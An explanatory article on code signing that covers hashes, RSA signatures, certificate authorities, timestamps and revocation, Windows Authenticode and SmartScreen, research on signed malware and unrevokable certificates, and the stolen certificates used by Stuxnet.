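# Code signing and publisher identity as a test of software authenticity

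## What a signature on software can prove

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program so that anyone who receives the program can check whether it has changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android all use some form of code signing. A certificate usually accompanies the signature and ties the key to a named company or person. Windows displays the name from that certificate after the words "Verified publisher".

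The need for code signing arose when people began downloading software. A customer who bought a boxed program in a shop could judge it by the brand and the shop, but a file from a web server comes with neither. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* divides what the downloader lacks into authenticity (knowing where the code came from) and integrity (knowing that nobody has tampered with it since publication). *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, makes much the same distinction but is more careful about origin. It says a signature identifies whoever controlled the code at the moment of signing, who need not be the person who wrote it.

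### From a file to a signature

Larkfield Software, an invented two-person firm, makes one product, PhotoSort, which files photographs into folders by date. Before release, Larkfield's signing tool runs PhotoSort through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. Its output begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual computer encoding. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or construct two different files with the same hash. Cryptographers have found ways to construct such pairs for some older functions. The CA/Browser Forum's *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a rulebook from a voluntary body of certificate issuers and software makers, has barred one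 of these functions, SHA-1, from code-signing certificates since June 2021.

A hash by itself protects only against accidents, because someone who replaces the file on a server can also replace the hash posted next to it. So Larkfield generates a key pair: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. In RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. For a hash h, the signature is

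s = h^d mod n,

the remainder after dividing h^d by n. Anyone can then compute s^e mod n, which gives h back. With toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and a checker who knows only n and e finds 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Finding d from the public numbers is as hard as splitting n into its prime factors. That is trivial for 33, but no publicly known method can do it for the 3,072-bit minimum that the CA/Browser Forum sets, a number of about 925 decimal digits. (Real schemes also pad the hash before the arithmetic. Microsoft and Apple both describe signing as "encrypting" the hash with the private key, which suits RSA but not every other scheme.)

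To check PhotoSort, a user's computer hashes the copy it received, recovers the original hash from the signature with Larkfield's public key, and compares the two. According to Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*, a match shows only that the data has not changed since "someone in possession of the signer's private key" signed it.

### From a key to a name

Nothing described so far links a key to the name Larkfield. An impostor can generate a key pair in a second and label it with any name. A code-signing certificate provides the link. It is a document in which a certificate authority (CA) states that a given public key belongs to a given publisher. The CA signs the certificate with its own private key.

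The CA's statement is only as reliable as the checks behind it, which are clerical work done by people reading documents. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, an individual applicant normally supplies a copy of a government photo ID, and may prove that the ID is theirs over a webcam or with a photograph of themselves holding it. For a company, the CA confirms the request through an address or telephone number that it verified from a source other than the applicant's representative. Extended-validation certificates, the stricter grade, require further checks on legal registration, place of business and the authority of the people who sign the forms.

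The user's computer verifies the CA's key using another certificate, which a higher CA has signed. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the root CA signs itself. The computer accepts the root because the maker of the operating system included it, not because of any mathematical proof. Operating systems differ in which CAs they accept. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025), the only developer certificates macOS recognises are those Apple issues.

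A signature can also be made without a certificate chain. Macs with Apple's own chips, on sale since November 2020, run only signed code, but according to *Mac Code Signing at 20* (2026), Apple does not require a developer certificate for it. An "ad hoc" signature is enough, and it names nobody whom a CA has checked. Apple points out that self-issued certificates let a computer confirm that version 2 of a program comes from the same signer as version 1, though not who that signer is. Some newer systems, such as Sigstore, have signers log in instead of submitting paperwork.

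### Expiry and revocation

Code-signing certificates expire, and people keep programs for much longer than a certificate lasts. Since 1 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum has capped new certificates at 460 days. Larkfield therefore requests a trusted timestamp when it signs a program. Its tool sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. Larkfield bundles this with the program, so that years later a computer can still verify that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

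Revocation cancels a certificate before it expires. If a thief copies Larkfield's private key, the CA must revoke the certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence of the theft. The same deadline applies once the CA has reasonable assurance that someone used the certificate to sign malicious code. The CA publishes the revocation in a list that computers download or through a server that they query.

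Revoking the certificate outright would also invalidate every legitimate copy of PhotoSort. The CA therefore attaches a date to the revocation, and software should continue to accept files with an earlier timestamp. The date is hard to choose. Kim (2020), in *Understanding Adversary Behavior and Security Threats in Public Key Infrastructures*, works through a case in which one certificate signs two legitimate programs and three malicious ones, and the CA sets the revocation date just after the earliest malicious signing. Two malicious files and one legitimate program lose their validity. The earliest malicious file has a trusted timestamp from before that date, so its signature remains valid despite the revocation. Backdating the revocation to the day of issue would invalidate that file too, but the publisher would then have to re-sign and redistribute all its legitimate software. The Forum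 advises using the earliest date of suspected compromise, which the CA has to estimate, often from incomplete evidence.

### One byte changed

Suppose a user downloads PhotoSort from a mirror site where somebody has altered one byte of the program. Her computer hashes the file and gets a string quite different from the one it recovers from the signature. This mismatch alone is enough for verification to fail, even though Larkfield's certificate still leads to a trusted root and has not expired or been revoked.

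A signature can reveal changes only in the part of the file it covers. Microsoft notes that its Authenticode format leaves some of the file unsigned so that publishers can add more signatures and timestamps later. Microsoft therefore claims integrity for the code, not for the whole file.

The person who altered the byte could try to make the changed program pass the check. He can easily compute a new hash, but he needs Larkfield's private key to turn it into a signature that matches Larkfield's public key. If he signed with his own key, the hashes would match, but no certificate would connect his key to a trusted root. If he then got a certificate in his own name from a CA, every automatic check would pass. The only remaining sign of trouble would be an unfamiliar name on the screen, which helps only users who look at it and know that PhotoSort comes from Larkfield. If he stole Larkfield's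 key, or persuaded a CA to issue him a certificate in Larkfield's name, the screen would show Larkfield's name as well.

### Four claims under one label

A user who reads "Verified publisher: Larkfield Software" is apt to take in four separate claims at once:

1. The signed bytes are unchanged.
2. A particular private key signed them.
3. Larkfield controlled that key at the time.
4. Larkfield's software does what the user wants.

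Cryptography strongly supports the claims about the bytes and the key if the hash function and the signature scheme are sound.

Larkfield's control of the key depends on the CA having checked the right firm's papers and on Larkfield having kept the key to itself. The threats that Cooper and colleagues list include a failure of each kind, the issue of unauthorised certificates and the theft of the signing key. A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically valid, and Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* warns that malicious code signed with one would appear to come from the legitimate publisher. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum has required publishers to keep their keys in tamper-resistant hardware. This makes a key much harder to copy, but it gives less protection against an intruder who can operate the machine that the hardware is plugged into.

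Neither the cryptography nor the identity check shows whether the software is any good, as the issuers acknowledge. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines For The Issuance And Management Of Extended Validation Code Signing Certificates* (2016) state that even the stricter grade of certificate does not warrant that code is free of malware or bugs, that the publisher is honest, or that the code is "safe" to install. A certificate also isn't tied to a particular program, so Larkfield could use the same one to sign PhotoSort and a password stealer, and users would see the same label on both. Larkfield could even sign the password stealer by accident, if an intruder had slipped it into PhotoSort's source code before the signing tool ran.

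Microsoft originally justified code signing on the grounds of accountability, not as proof that signed software behaves well. It argued that publishers who have to put their names to their software will think twice about distributing something harmful. If this incentive works, signed programs should be malicious less often than unsigned ones, though it takes statistics to show how much less often.

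### The signature as a diagnostic test

A doctor reads a test result in the light of how often sick and healthy people produce it, and a valid signature calls for the same treatment. By Bayes' rule in its odds form,

odds of malice after seeing a valid signature = odds before × (share of malware with a valid signature ÷ share of honest software with one).

The following numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 downloaded programs, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are benign. Of the benign programs, 80% (7,920) have a valid signature. Only the share of malicious programs with a valid signature varies from row to row.

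| Share of malware with a valid signature (invented) | Malicious files among all signed files | Chance that a signed file is malicious | Chance that an unsigned file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 of 7,924 | 0.05% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 40 of 7,960 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 80 of 8,000 | 1% | 1% |

Before checking the signature, the user faces a 1% chance that the software is malicious. In this example, 80% of honest software is signed. If 4% of malware is signed, a valid signature cuts the odds of malice by a factor of twenty. If 40% is signed, it only halves them, and if 80% is signed, it doesn't change them at all. In all three rows of the table, every signature is valid and the cryptography works as designed.

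The starting odds matter as well. Suppose half of the programs that arrive as attachments from unknown senders are malicious, and the 40% and 80% shares in the middle row apply to them too. A valid signature then lowers the chance that a program is malicious from one in two to one in three, and few people would run a program at that risk.

Attackers partly control the share of malware that is signed, unlike the error rate of a blood test, which the patient doesn't control. The more a signature lowers suspicion, the more reason attackers have to obtain one. How often they do so has to be measured, and counts of signed malware are not enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), assembled more than three million malicious Windows files with signatures, some valid and many not, but the collection contains no honest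 software, so it can't supply the figures for a table like the one above. They do report that Windows shows the user the same notice for malware as for benign software when the malware carries a valid signature under a certificate from a publicly trusted CA.

The last column of the table covers unsigned files. Even in the top row, where a missing signature is most informative, 1,980 of the 2,076 unsigned files are legitimate. PhotoSort was the same program just before Larkfield signed it, and plenty of legitimate software goes unsigned. In 2018, Cooper and colleagues described code signing as "not yet ubiquitous", and a hobbyist may not want to pay for a certificate or do the paperwork. Membership of Apple's developer programme, which includes the certificates, costs $99 a year.

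A missing signature leaves a file's origin open but does not show that the file is fake. The CA/Browser Forum's 2016 guidelines made a similar distinction for operating systems, which were to reject code whose certificate a CA had revoked but treat code whose certificate failed for any other reason as unsigned. A user can also establish a file's origin without a signature. If Larkfield posts PhotoSort's hash on its own website and the user's copy matches it, she can be as sure that she has the file Larkfield meant to publish as she is that the website is Larkfield's.

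## Authenticode: how Windows programs are signed, and how often malware passes

Authenticode is Microsoft's format for signatures on Windows programs, together with the rules Windows follows when it checks them. Microsoft published the specification in 2008, but security specialists still complain that no single document explains the whole system. Vuorikoski (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, answered one such complaint on a mailing list by posting the specification's overview. According to the overview, a signature by itself does not convey "any information about the intent or quality of the software", except in schemes such as Microsoft's Windows Logo Program, where the signer signs only software that has passed certain tests.

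### What the signature covers

Windows programs, libraries and drivers share a file layout called Portable Executable (PE). A PE file starts with headers, followed by sections of code and data, and a signed one usually ends with a signature block. The signing tool has to hash the file before it can make the signature, but adding the signature changes the file, so the tool leaves some parts out of the hash. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) lists three of them: the signature block itself, the header field that points to the block, and the file's checksum, which changes when the block is added.

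Kotzias and colleagues call the resulting value the Authentihash, to distinguish it from an ordinary file hash, which covers every byte. If Larkfield signs one build of PhotoSort with two certificates, the two copies have different file hashes but the same Authentihash.

The tool writes the Authentihash into the signature block, signs it with Larkfield's private key, and adds Larkfield's certificate and those of the CAs above it. It can leave out the root certificate, because Windows keeps its own copies of the roots it trusts. A file can carry several independent signatures. According to Trail of Bits' *Verifying Windows binaries, without Windows* (2020), this helps a publisher whose customers run different versions of Windows, some of which may not trust a particular CA. Publishers can also list the hashes of many files in a separate signed catalogue, though most publishers other than Microsoft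 embed signatures in the files themselves.

Adding data to the unhashed parts of a signed file does not invalidate the signature. Microsoft's *understanding pe signatures* describes services that insert data into installers after the publisher has signed them, for instance in the padding of the signature block. Windows does not execute the inserted bytes, but a badly designed program might read them and act on them as if the signature protected them. Attackers were exploiting this by 2013. Microsoft responded with an optional setting that makes Windows reject a signature if its padding contains anything but zeros. The setting has no effect on files that Windows verifies through a catalogue.

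### The countersigned timestamp

Larkfield's tool sends the timestamp authority a hash of the signature, not of the program. The tool then adds the authority's countersignature and certificates to the signature block. A timestamped copy of PhotoSort therefore contains two certificate chains, one leading from Larkfield to a root and one from the timestamp authority to a root.

A timestamp does not mean that anyone has examined the software. When Kotzias and colleagues surveyed the market in 2015, the eleven CAs that advertised timestamping all offered it free and without a login. Malware authors could use these services as easily as Larkfield could, and 42% of the signed files in the researchers' collection of malicious and unwanted software had a timestamp.

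### What Windows checks and what the user sees

When a user starts the downloaded PhotoSort, Windows calls a function named WinVerifyTrust. Under the default policy, a signature is valid if it meets these conditions:

1. The certificates form a chain from Larkfield's certificate to a root that Windows trusts.
2. Nothing in the certificates rules out their use for code signing.
3. None of the certificates is in the computer's local store of untrusted certificates.
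4. Every certificate is within its validity period, or a timestamp shows that Larkfield signed while its certificate was valid.
5. No CA has revoked the certificates with effect from the time of the timestamp or earlier. This check is optional, but programs often use it.
6. The signature matches Larkfield's public key, and the Authentihash that Windows computes equals the one in the signature block.

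Microsoft's specification sets out the conditions, but the code that applies them is proprietary. Kotzias and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn how it handles unclear cases only by testing or reverse-engineering it.

By default, Windows makes this check before running an ordinary program that came from a network or asks for administrator rights. The wording of the message varies between versions of Windows, but a valid signature generally produces a confirmation window with the publisher's name and a mild warning icon. If the signature is invalid or missing, the window describes the publisher as unknown or untrusted and has a more alarming icon. The user can usually proceed in both cases. The rule is stricter for drivers, which run with more power over the machine. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have required a driver to be signed before they load it.

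SmartScreen, a reputation service in Windows, can warn users about a program even if it has a valid signature. Microsoft's developer guide *smartscreen reputation* describes what happens on a first download. A program from the Microsoft Store triggers no warning. Until it builds up a reputation, a program signed with a valid certificate from a CA triggers a warning that Windows does not recognise it, though the warning shows the verified publisher's name. An unsigned program triggers the message "Windows protected your PC", and the user has to choose "Run anyway", an option that an employer can remove. Windows treats a program signed with a certificate the publisher issued to itself as unsigned.

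PhotoSort could therefore pass every cryptographic test on its release day and still be treated as suspicious by SmartScreen. According to text/plain's blog post *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), publishers could avoid the wait from about 2013 to about 2019 by signing with an extended-validation (EV) certificate, which gave any file a good reputation by default. Now every certificate has to build its own reputation. A fraudster can no longer use a new EV certificate as a shortcut, but a thief who steals a long-established publisher's key would presumably benefit from that publisher's reputation.

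SmartScreen checks only the main file that the user starts. Smart App Control, an optional feature of Windows 11, also checks the other code that the program loads.

### The rules for getting a certificate

The current industry rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *CSCBR 3.11.0*, lets a CA confirm a company's identity through a government register, a regularly updated commercial database, a site visit, or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. If the company is less than three years old, the CA must also verify the identity of the person who applied, which makes a new shell company somewhat harder to use. For an EV certificate, the CA must also confirm that the company does business, and someone who did not collect the documents must review them for discrepancies.

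The rulebook also requires a CA to keep a database of the certificates it has revoked over malicious code and the applications it has rejected. The CA must refuse any applicant it has found to have signed malicious code on purpose. It may issue a new certificate to a publisher whose key was stolen, but after a second theft it normally may not issue another unless a software supplier such as Microsoft expressly authorises it. The rules recommend, but do not require, that the CA consult an outside database of known malware publishers.

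Before June 2023, a publisher with an ordinary certificate had to promise to keep its signing key on some kind of protected device, which could be a plain USB token kept apart from the signing computer between sessions. The rules now require tamper-resistant hardware, and the CA has to verify that the publisher uses it. Publishers can own the hardware or use it through a cloud provider or a signing service. To verify this, the CA can, for example, ship the device itself or require cryptographic evidence that the device generated the key and will not export it.

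The 460-day limit on new certificates replaced one of 39 months. Microsoft proposed the change, and seven CAs voted for it, with two abstaining and none against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot CSC-31*, 2025). A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can keep signing with a stolen key. It should matter less to people who obtain certificates under false identities, because they already prefer short ones. Among the few hundred such certificates that Zhao and colleagues could identify, 84% ran for about a year, compared with 29% of the certificates on benign software. The limit also does not affect timestamped signatures.

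### When the revocation date comes too late

Kotzias and colleagues tested how Windows treats signatures after a CA revokes the certificate. Windows rejects a signature without a timestamp, no matter when the publisher made it. It accepts a timestamped signature if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation date, so an honest publisher's older software can remain valid.

The same rule can protect malware. In an invented example, a CA issues a certificate on 2 March 2026 to Corvane Utilities, a company that exists only on paper. On 9 March its owner signs and timestamps 300 variants of a password stealer, and on 20 April he releases the first 50. An antivirus firm alerts the CA on 4 May, and the CA revokes the certificate the next day.

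| Revocation date the CA chooses | Reason for the choice | Variants that still have a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2026 | The day the CA acted | 300 |
| 20 April 2026 | The first known appearance of the malware | 300 |
| 2 March 2026 | The day the CA issued the certificate | 0 |

If the revocation has either of the later dates, the owner can keep releasing the other 250 variants, and Windows will still name Corvane Utilities as their verified publisher. Kotzias and colleagues call a revocation that leaves earlier signatures valid "soft". For certificates like Corvane's, they propose a "hard" revocation, dated to the day the certificate was issued. The fraudster cannot avoid this by using an older timestamp, because a timestamp counts only if it falls within the certificate's validity period.

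Hard revocation does no harm to honest customers when the certificate's owner has none, but after a theft from a firm like Larkfield it would also invalidate the signatures on the firm's genuine software. There also isn't always a date that separates the good files from the bad. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign benign software after the theft, usually because the victim had not noticed it. The CA also has to work out whether the key was really stolen. Kotzias and colleagues warn that a fraudster could report his own key as stolen to get a soft revocation, which would leave his earlier malware validly signed.

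CAs often set the wrong revocation date. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates for which they had malicious files with timestamps. For 322 of them (24%), the revocation date fell after the earliest abuse, so 2,792 malicious files remained valid. CAs had used hard revocation for 941 of the 1,354 certificates. The current rules let a CA correct the date in later revocation lists.

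### Malware and unwanted programs

Counts of "signed malware" often combine malware in the narrow sense (trojans, ransomware and other plainly harmful programs) with potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), such as adware and installers that bundle other products. PUP makers are often registered companies that can give a certificate authority genuine documents.

Kotzias and colleagues took 356,931 Windows programs from malware collections dating from 2006 to 2015 and kept those that more than three antivirus engines flagged. Of these, 142,513 were signed. Between 88% and 95% of the signed files were potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), depending on how the researchers classified them. Almost all the signed PUPs (99.8%) used certificates from certificate authorities (CAs), compared with 37% of the signed malware. The CAs' identity check seems to have hindered malware authors somewhat and PUP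 makers hardly at all. One PUP operation, OutBrowse, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates from five CAs.

This collection also contained unsigned files, so it can be used to estimate roughly what share of malware is signed, which is the figure needed to judge a signature as a diagnostic test. The published percentages imply that about 9% of the malware had some kind of signature, and perhaps 3% had one under a CA's certificate. The second figure is close to the 4% in the most favourable row of the previous section's table of invented numbers. These estimates are uncertain because most of the files came from VirusShare, a public malware repository whose collection methods the researchers did not know, and because the data are more than a decade old.

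### What Zhao and colleagues counted

Zhao and colleagues studied signature abuse on a much larger scale. They combined signed programs from VirusShare with 3.8 million signed files that a security company had flagged as malicious between 2006 and 2024. After removing duplicates, they ran the files through VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus engines, and kept the 3,216,113 that at least three engines flagged as malicious. They classed a file as a PUP if at least half of a panel of eleven engines labelled it as one, and as malware otherwise. They then checked every signature with SignTool, Microsoft's verification tool.

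| Kind of signature | Malware files | PUP files |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised, or does not match the file | 1,092,762 | 194,353 |
| Certificate leads to an untrusted root | 9,872 | 5,163 |
| Certificate from a public CA | 228,206 | 1,685,767 |
| All files | 1,330,838 | 1,885,275 |

A few files with two signatures appear in more than one row.

About 82% of the signed malware falls in the first row. Typically, the attacker has copied a signature from a legitimate program into his own, so the hashes don't match. The integrity check detects the mismatch, and Windows shows an unknown publisher. The copied signature may still reassure someone who sees only that the file has one.

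The 228,206 malware files in the third row are more serious, because the attacker could use a private key that a public CA had certified. About one in ten of these files had two signatures, usually so that the malware ran smoothly on both old and new versions of Windows. When Zhao and colleagues were writing, 91,346 of the files still passed SignTool's checks, including the revocation check. That is 40% of the malware signed through public CAs and 7% of all signed malware in the collection.

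Revocation explains only some of the failures among the other 136,860 files. Of the 228,206 files, 178,376 had certificates that no CA had revoked, so at least 87,000 files must have failed for some other reason. The most likely reason is that the certificate had expired and the attacker had skipped the optional step of timestamping the file.

SmartScreen or an antivirus program may still stop a file that passes SignTool, and this collection includes only files that several antivirus engines recognise. But recognition takes time, and until then a valid signature has more influence on whether people run the file. Malware in the study reached VirusTotal an average of 51 days after its signing date, or 66 days if it was signed with stolen keys.

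The study's total of 43,286 abused certificates needs a similar caveat, because it includes 20,672 that appeared with invalid signatures. An attacker can copy a certificate from someone else's program without holding its key. Public CAs issued 23,252 of the total, and 11,797 of those appeared on malware in the narrow sense. These came from 46 CAs and named holders in 114 countries.

File counts do not measure how common signed malware is. An attacker can generate thousands of slightly different files from one program, while a targeted attack may use a single file. One certificate, issued in July 2013, accounts for 2,089 malware files in the collection. The counts also don't show how many computers each file infected, and they leave out malware that every engine missed. In the researchers' data, malware signed under public CAs' certificates was four times as common for 2017 to 2023 as for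 the seven years before, but a change in what the security company collected could account for part of the rise.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues obtained a separate set of 15.2 million benign files, all of them signed. The set therefore can't be used to estimate what share of benign software is signed, but it can be used to compare CAs. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign had a larger share of the abused certificates than of the benign market, and Microsoft had a smaller one. The researchers found no significant relationship between what a CA charged for a one-year certificate and how many of its certificates attackers abused.

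### How the attackers got the keys

Attackers get working certificates either by stealing a publisher's key, as the makers of Stuxnet did, or by using a false identity to obtain a certificate from a CA. Some buy certificates that were obtained under false identities.

Zhao and colleagues told the cases apart by the reasons CAs give for revoking certificates. They took "key compromise" to mean that the key had been stolen, and "privilege withdrawn" to mean that the attacker had dealt with the CA directly. They then looked up the company's name in OpenCorporates, a database of registered businesses. If it was listed, they concluded that the attacker had used a real company's identity, and if not, that he had invented one. Finally, they extended each label to other certificates with the same key or nearly the same name.

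The method could label only 602 of the 23,252 certificates, or about 3%: 284 with stolen keys, 193 with borrowed identities and 125 with invented ones. These are not a random sample, because a certificate gets a label only if a CA revoked it and gave a useful reason, or if it resembles one that was labelled this way. CAs have become more open about their reasons in recent years, so newer cases are over-represented. The split between borrowed and invented identities is also uncertain. When the researchers searched official records by hand for 50 companies, they found that OpenCorporates covered about 90% of them, so some of the "invented" companies probably exist. The figures show that all three methods are in use, but not which is the most common.

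### Certificates that nobody revokes

CAs had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates on malware, or 17.6%. Kotzias and colleagues found almost the same rate, 17%, in 2015. *Certified Malware*, the 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras that Zhao and colleagues use as a benchmark, found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111 certificates, or 24%. The apparent decline since then is weak evidence of a real change, because a sample of 111 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The small improvement that Zhao and colleagues see in revocation dates is also uncertain, because the earlier figure, 7 wrong dates out of 27, comes from an even smaller sample.

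The rate is low partly because CAs mostly wait for someone to report abuse. The Forum's rules require a CA to begin investigating a report within 24 hours, but they do not similarly require it to look for malware. Victims of key theft often do not report it because they do not know it happened.

A CA that revokes an attacker's certificates can still lose track of him. In one case, antivirus engines first detected an attacker's malware on 25 June 2021, and Sectigo revoked his two earliest certificates with full backdating. He then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under false identities, and it eventually revoked only about half of them. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of certificates, each apparently belonging to a single holder, in which CAs had revoked some and left others active.

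Another group of certificates may be impossible for any CA to revoke. A CA almost always signs a customer's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which has its own expiry date and is itself signed with the CA's root key. The CA must also sign its revocation notices, or anyone could forge one and disable Larkfield's software. By default, Windows expects the notice to be signed by the same intermediate certificate that issued the certificate being revoked.

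When an intermediate certificate expires, CAs that follow a certain European standard must destroy its private key. They can then no longer sign a revocation notice that Windows will accept. Windows continues to accept the malware's signature, however, because its timestamp shows that the attacker signed while all the certificates were valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked for this reason "ghost certificates".

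They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates on malware, or 39%, met the conditions. In most cases the intermediate had expired. In 411 cases the CA, such as StartCom, had gone out of business and stopped publishing revocation information. The researchers inferred the total from data about the certificates without asking about each one, so some may still be revocable. One large CA confirmed that it could not revoke certificates they had reported, because the intermediate had expired.

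Zhao and colleagues blame the design of the system for this, not negligence by the CAs. That is fair once the intermediate certificate has expired, but before then a CA could have revoked any of these certificates in the ordinary way. The average malware file reached VirusTotal within two months of signing, yet many certificates became ghost certificates because the malware was detected late and reported slowly.

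### Proposed remedies

For ghost certificates, Zhao and colleagues want Windows to accept revocation notices signed with a key outside the chain that issued the certificate. A CA could then renew that key for as long as signed files remained in circulation. Microsoft would have to change how Windows verifies signatures, and the Forum would probably have to change its rules too. At present, only the CA that issued a certificate, or a server which that CA has certified, may sign the online revocation server's answers about it. Neither change would help with a CA that has closed, unless somebody else gained the authority to revoke its certificates.

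Windows has one mechanism that needs no CA, the local store of untrusted certificates. Kotzias and colleagues published a blacklist of more than 2,170 certificates that users could install there, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that security products maintain lists of high-risk certificates. However, one ghost certificate in Zhao and colleagues' study, issued in 2016, appeared on more than 60 benign programs before it appeared on malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes the signature check. Blocking the certificate would stop this malware, but it would also block the benign programs.

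Attackers often return to a CA with a slightly altered name, so Zhao and colleagues also want CAs to reject names with invisible characters, pointless punctuation or lookalike letters. One certificate they found was in the name of "STELLAR PC SOLUTlONS", with a lower-case L in place of the capital I. This rule would be easy to apply, but lookalikes made up only about 5% of the alterations. Changes of capitalisation and changes in the abbreviation for the type of company, such as the Russian "OOO" for "LLC", each accounted for 35%. Honest firms also write their names in different ways, so a CA would have to compare applicants' names and investigate the matches. Some CAs told the researchers that they had tried to flag suspicious identities, with limited success.

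Comparing names within one CA also doesn't stop an attacker from applying to another. The Forum requires each CA to keep a list of past offenders for its own use. In the study, 1,255 of the 3,484 groups of related certificates included certificates from more than one CA, though some of these groups may reflect ordinary renewals. Kotzias and colleagues recommended in 2015 that CAs share information about revocations. Zhao and colleagues go further and ask CAs to publish details of the entities behind revoked certificates and to record new certificates in public logs. If Larkfield watched the log, it could then discover a certificate that a CA had issued to an impostor in its name. The log would not reveal the theft of Larkfield's existing key, because the thief needs no new certificate.

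The researchers ask CAs to search for abuse themselves, for example by using antivirus engines to monitor what people sign with the certificates they issue. The researchers notified every CA they could reach, including the 20 with the most abused certificates. By publication, Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust had confirmed the reports and revoked certificates.

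## Stuxnet and Flame: stolen keys and a forged certificate

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, spread through Windows machines in search of industrial control equipment. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, concluded that its makers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. The target was Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and the worm is usually attributed to teams from the United States and Israel, as in Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0*. Windows accepted the worm's drivers as the work of two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, because the attackers could use both companies' signing keys.

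### The signed drivers

| | Realtek's certificate | JMicron's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers signed | mrxcls.sys, mrxnet.sys | jmidebs.sys |
| First known use | Signed on 25 January 2010 | Found on 17 July 2010 |
| Expiry | 11 June 2010 | 25 July 2012 |
| Revocation by the CA, VeriSign | 16 July 2010 | By 22 July 2010 |

One of the two drivers signed in Realtek's name restarted the worm each time the computer booted, and the other hid its files. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the worm on 17 June 2010, and VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate a month later. The next day the antivirus firm ESET found the JMicron driver, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*. The timing suggests that the attackers were replacing the revoked certificate, but they could have prepared the new driver before the revocation. F-Secure, another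 antivirus firm, found that the JMicron driver did much the same job as the earlier ones.

Securelist, the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky, reported that the company's customers had encountered the JMicron driver only twice since 20 July, once in Russia and once in Ukraine.

### What the signatures gained the attackers

Stuxnet's drivers did not have to be signed, because it ran only on 32-bit Windows. Those versions might warn a person installing an unsigned driver, but a program with administrator rights could load one without asking. A version of Stuxnet from June 2009 had an unsigned driver and still spread. The security writer Bruce Schneier remarked at the time that Windows drivers "have to be signed, of course", which was true of 64-bit Windows from Vista onwards but not of the versions Stuxnet ran on.

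The signatures therefore helped the attackers avoid suspicion more than they helped them gain access. Security products tended to trust signed files, as Securelist pointed out, and Realtek was one of the largest makers of computer components. Randy Abrams (2010) wrote in *Why steal digital certificates* that a person who inspected the certificate would see nothing suspicious either.

It is hard to say how long the stolen keys delayed detection. The signed drivers went unreported for 143 days, more than twice the 66-day average that Zhao and colleagues found for malware signed with stolen keys. But Stuxnet was also built to stay hidden, and the unsigned version had gone unnoticed for even longer.

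### Correct checks, wrong publisher

The driver mrxnet.sys passed every check that Windows makes on a signature, and each result was correct. Nobody had altered the driver since it was signed, and the signature matched Realtek's public key. VeriSign had issued the certificate to the real Realtek, and it was still valid on 25 January 2010.

The false step was the inference from "Realtek's key signed this" to "Realtek signed this", which holds only if nobody else can use the key. The check cannot test that condition, because a thief's signature passes just as reliably as the owner's. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

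odds of a thief after the check = odds before × (chance that a thief's signature passes ÷ chance that Realtek's passes) = odds before × 1.

A user who put the chance of a stolen key at one in a million before checking the signature should keep that estimate afterward, because a valid signature is equally likely whether or not the key was stolen. Stronger cryptography would not change that. Only evidence from outside the signature can change the odds. For example, a driver that hides files on a USB stick suggests a stolen key, because a maker of sound chips has no reason to ship one.

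ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reports that the firm compared the certificate on the malicious driver with the one on a genuine package of JMicron drivers and found that they were the same. This ruled out the possibility that an impostor had obtained a separate certificate in JMicron's name. ESET concluded that somebody had stolen JMicron's certificate, but the comparison could not show who had used the key or how they got it.

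### What revocation could still do

When the first driver came to light, Securelist thought that revoking Realtek's certificate was not feasible because it would make an enormous amount of Realtek's own software unusable. VeriSign revoked it within days, but according to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, Stuxnet could still infect computers and its driver would still load without a warning. This is partly because Windows loads some drivers so early in start-up that it has no network connection to check a certificate with a CA.

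Revocation can only lead other computers to reject what the attackers sign. The attackers still have the key, so they can keep signing malware, although Kaspersky's researchers said that revocation's one effect was to stop them from doing so.

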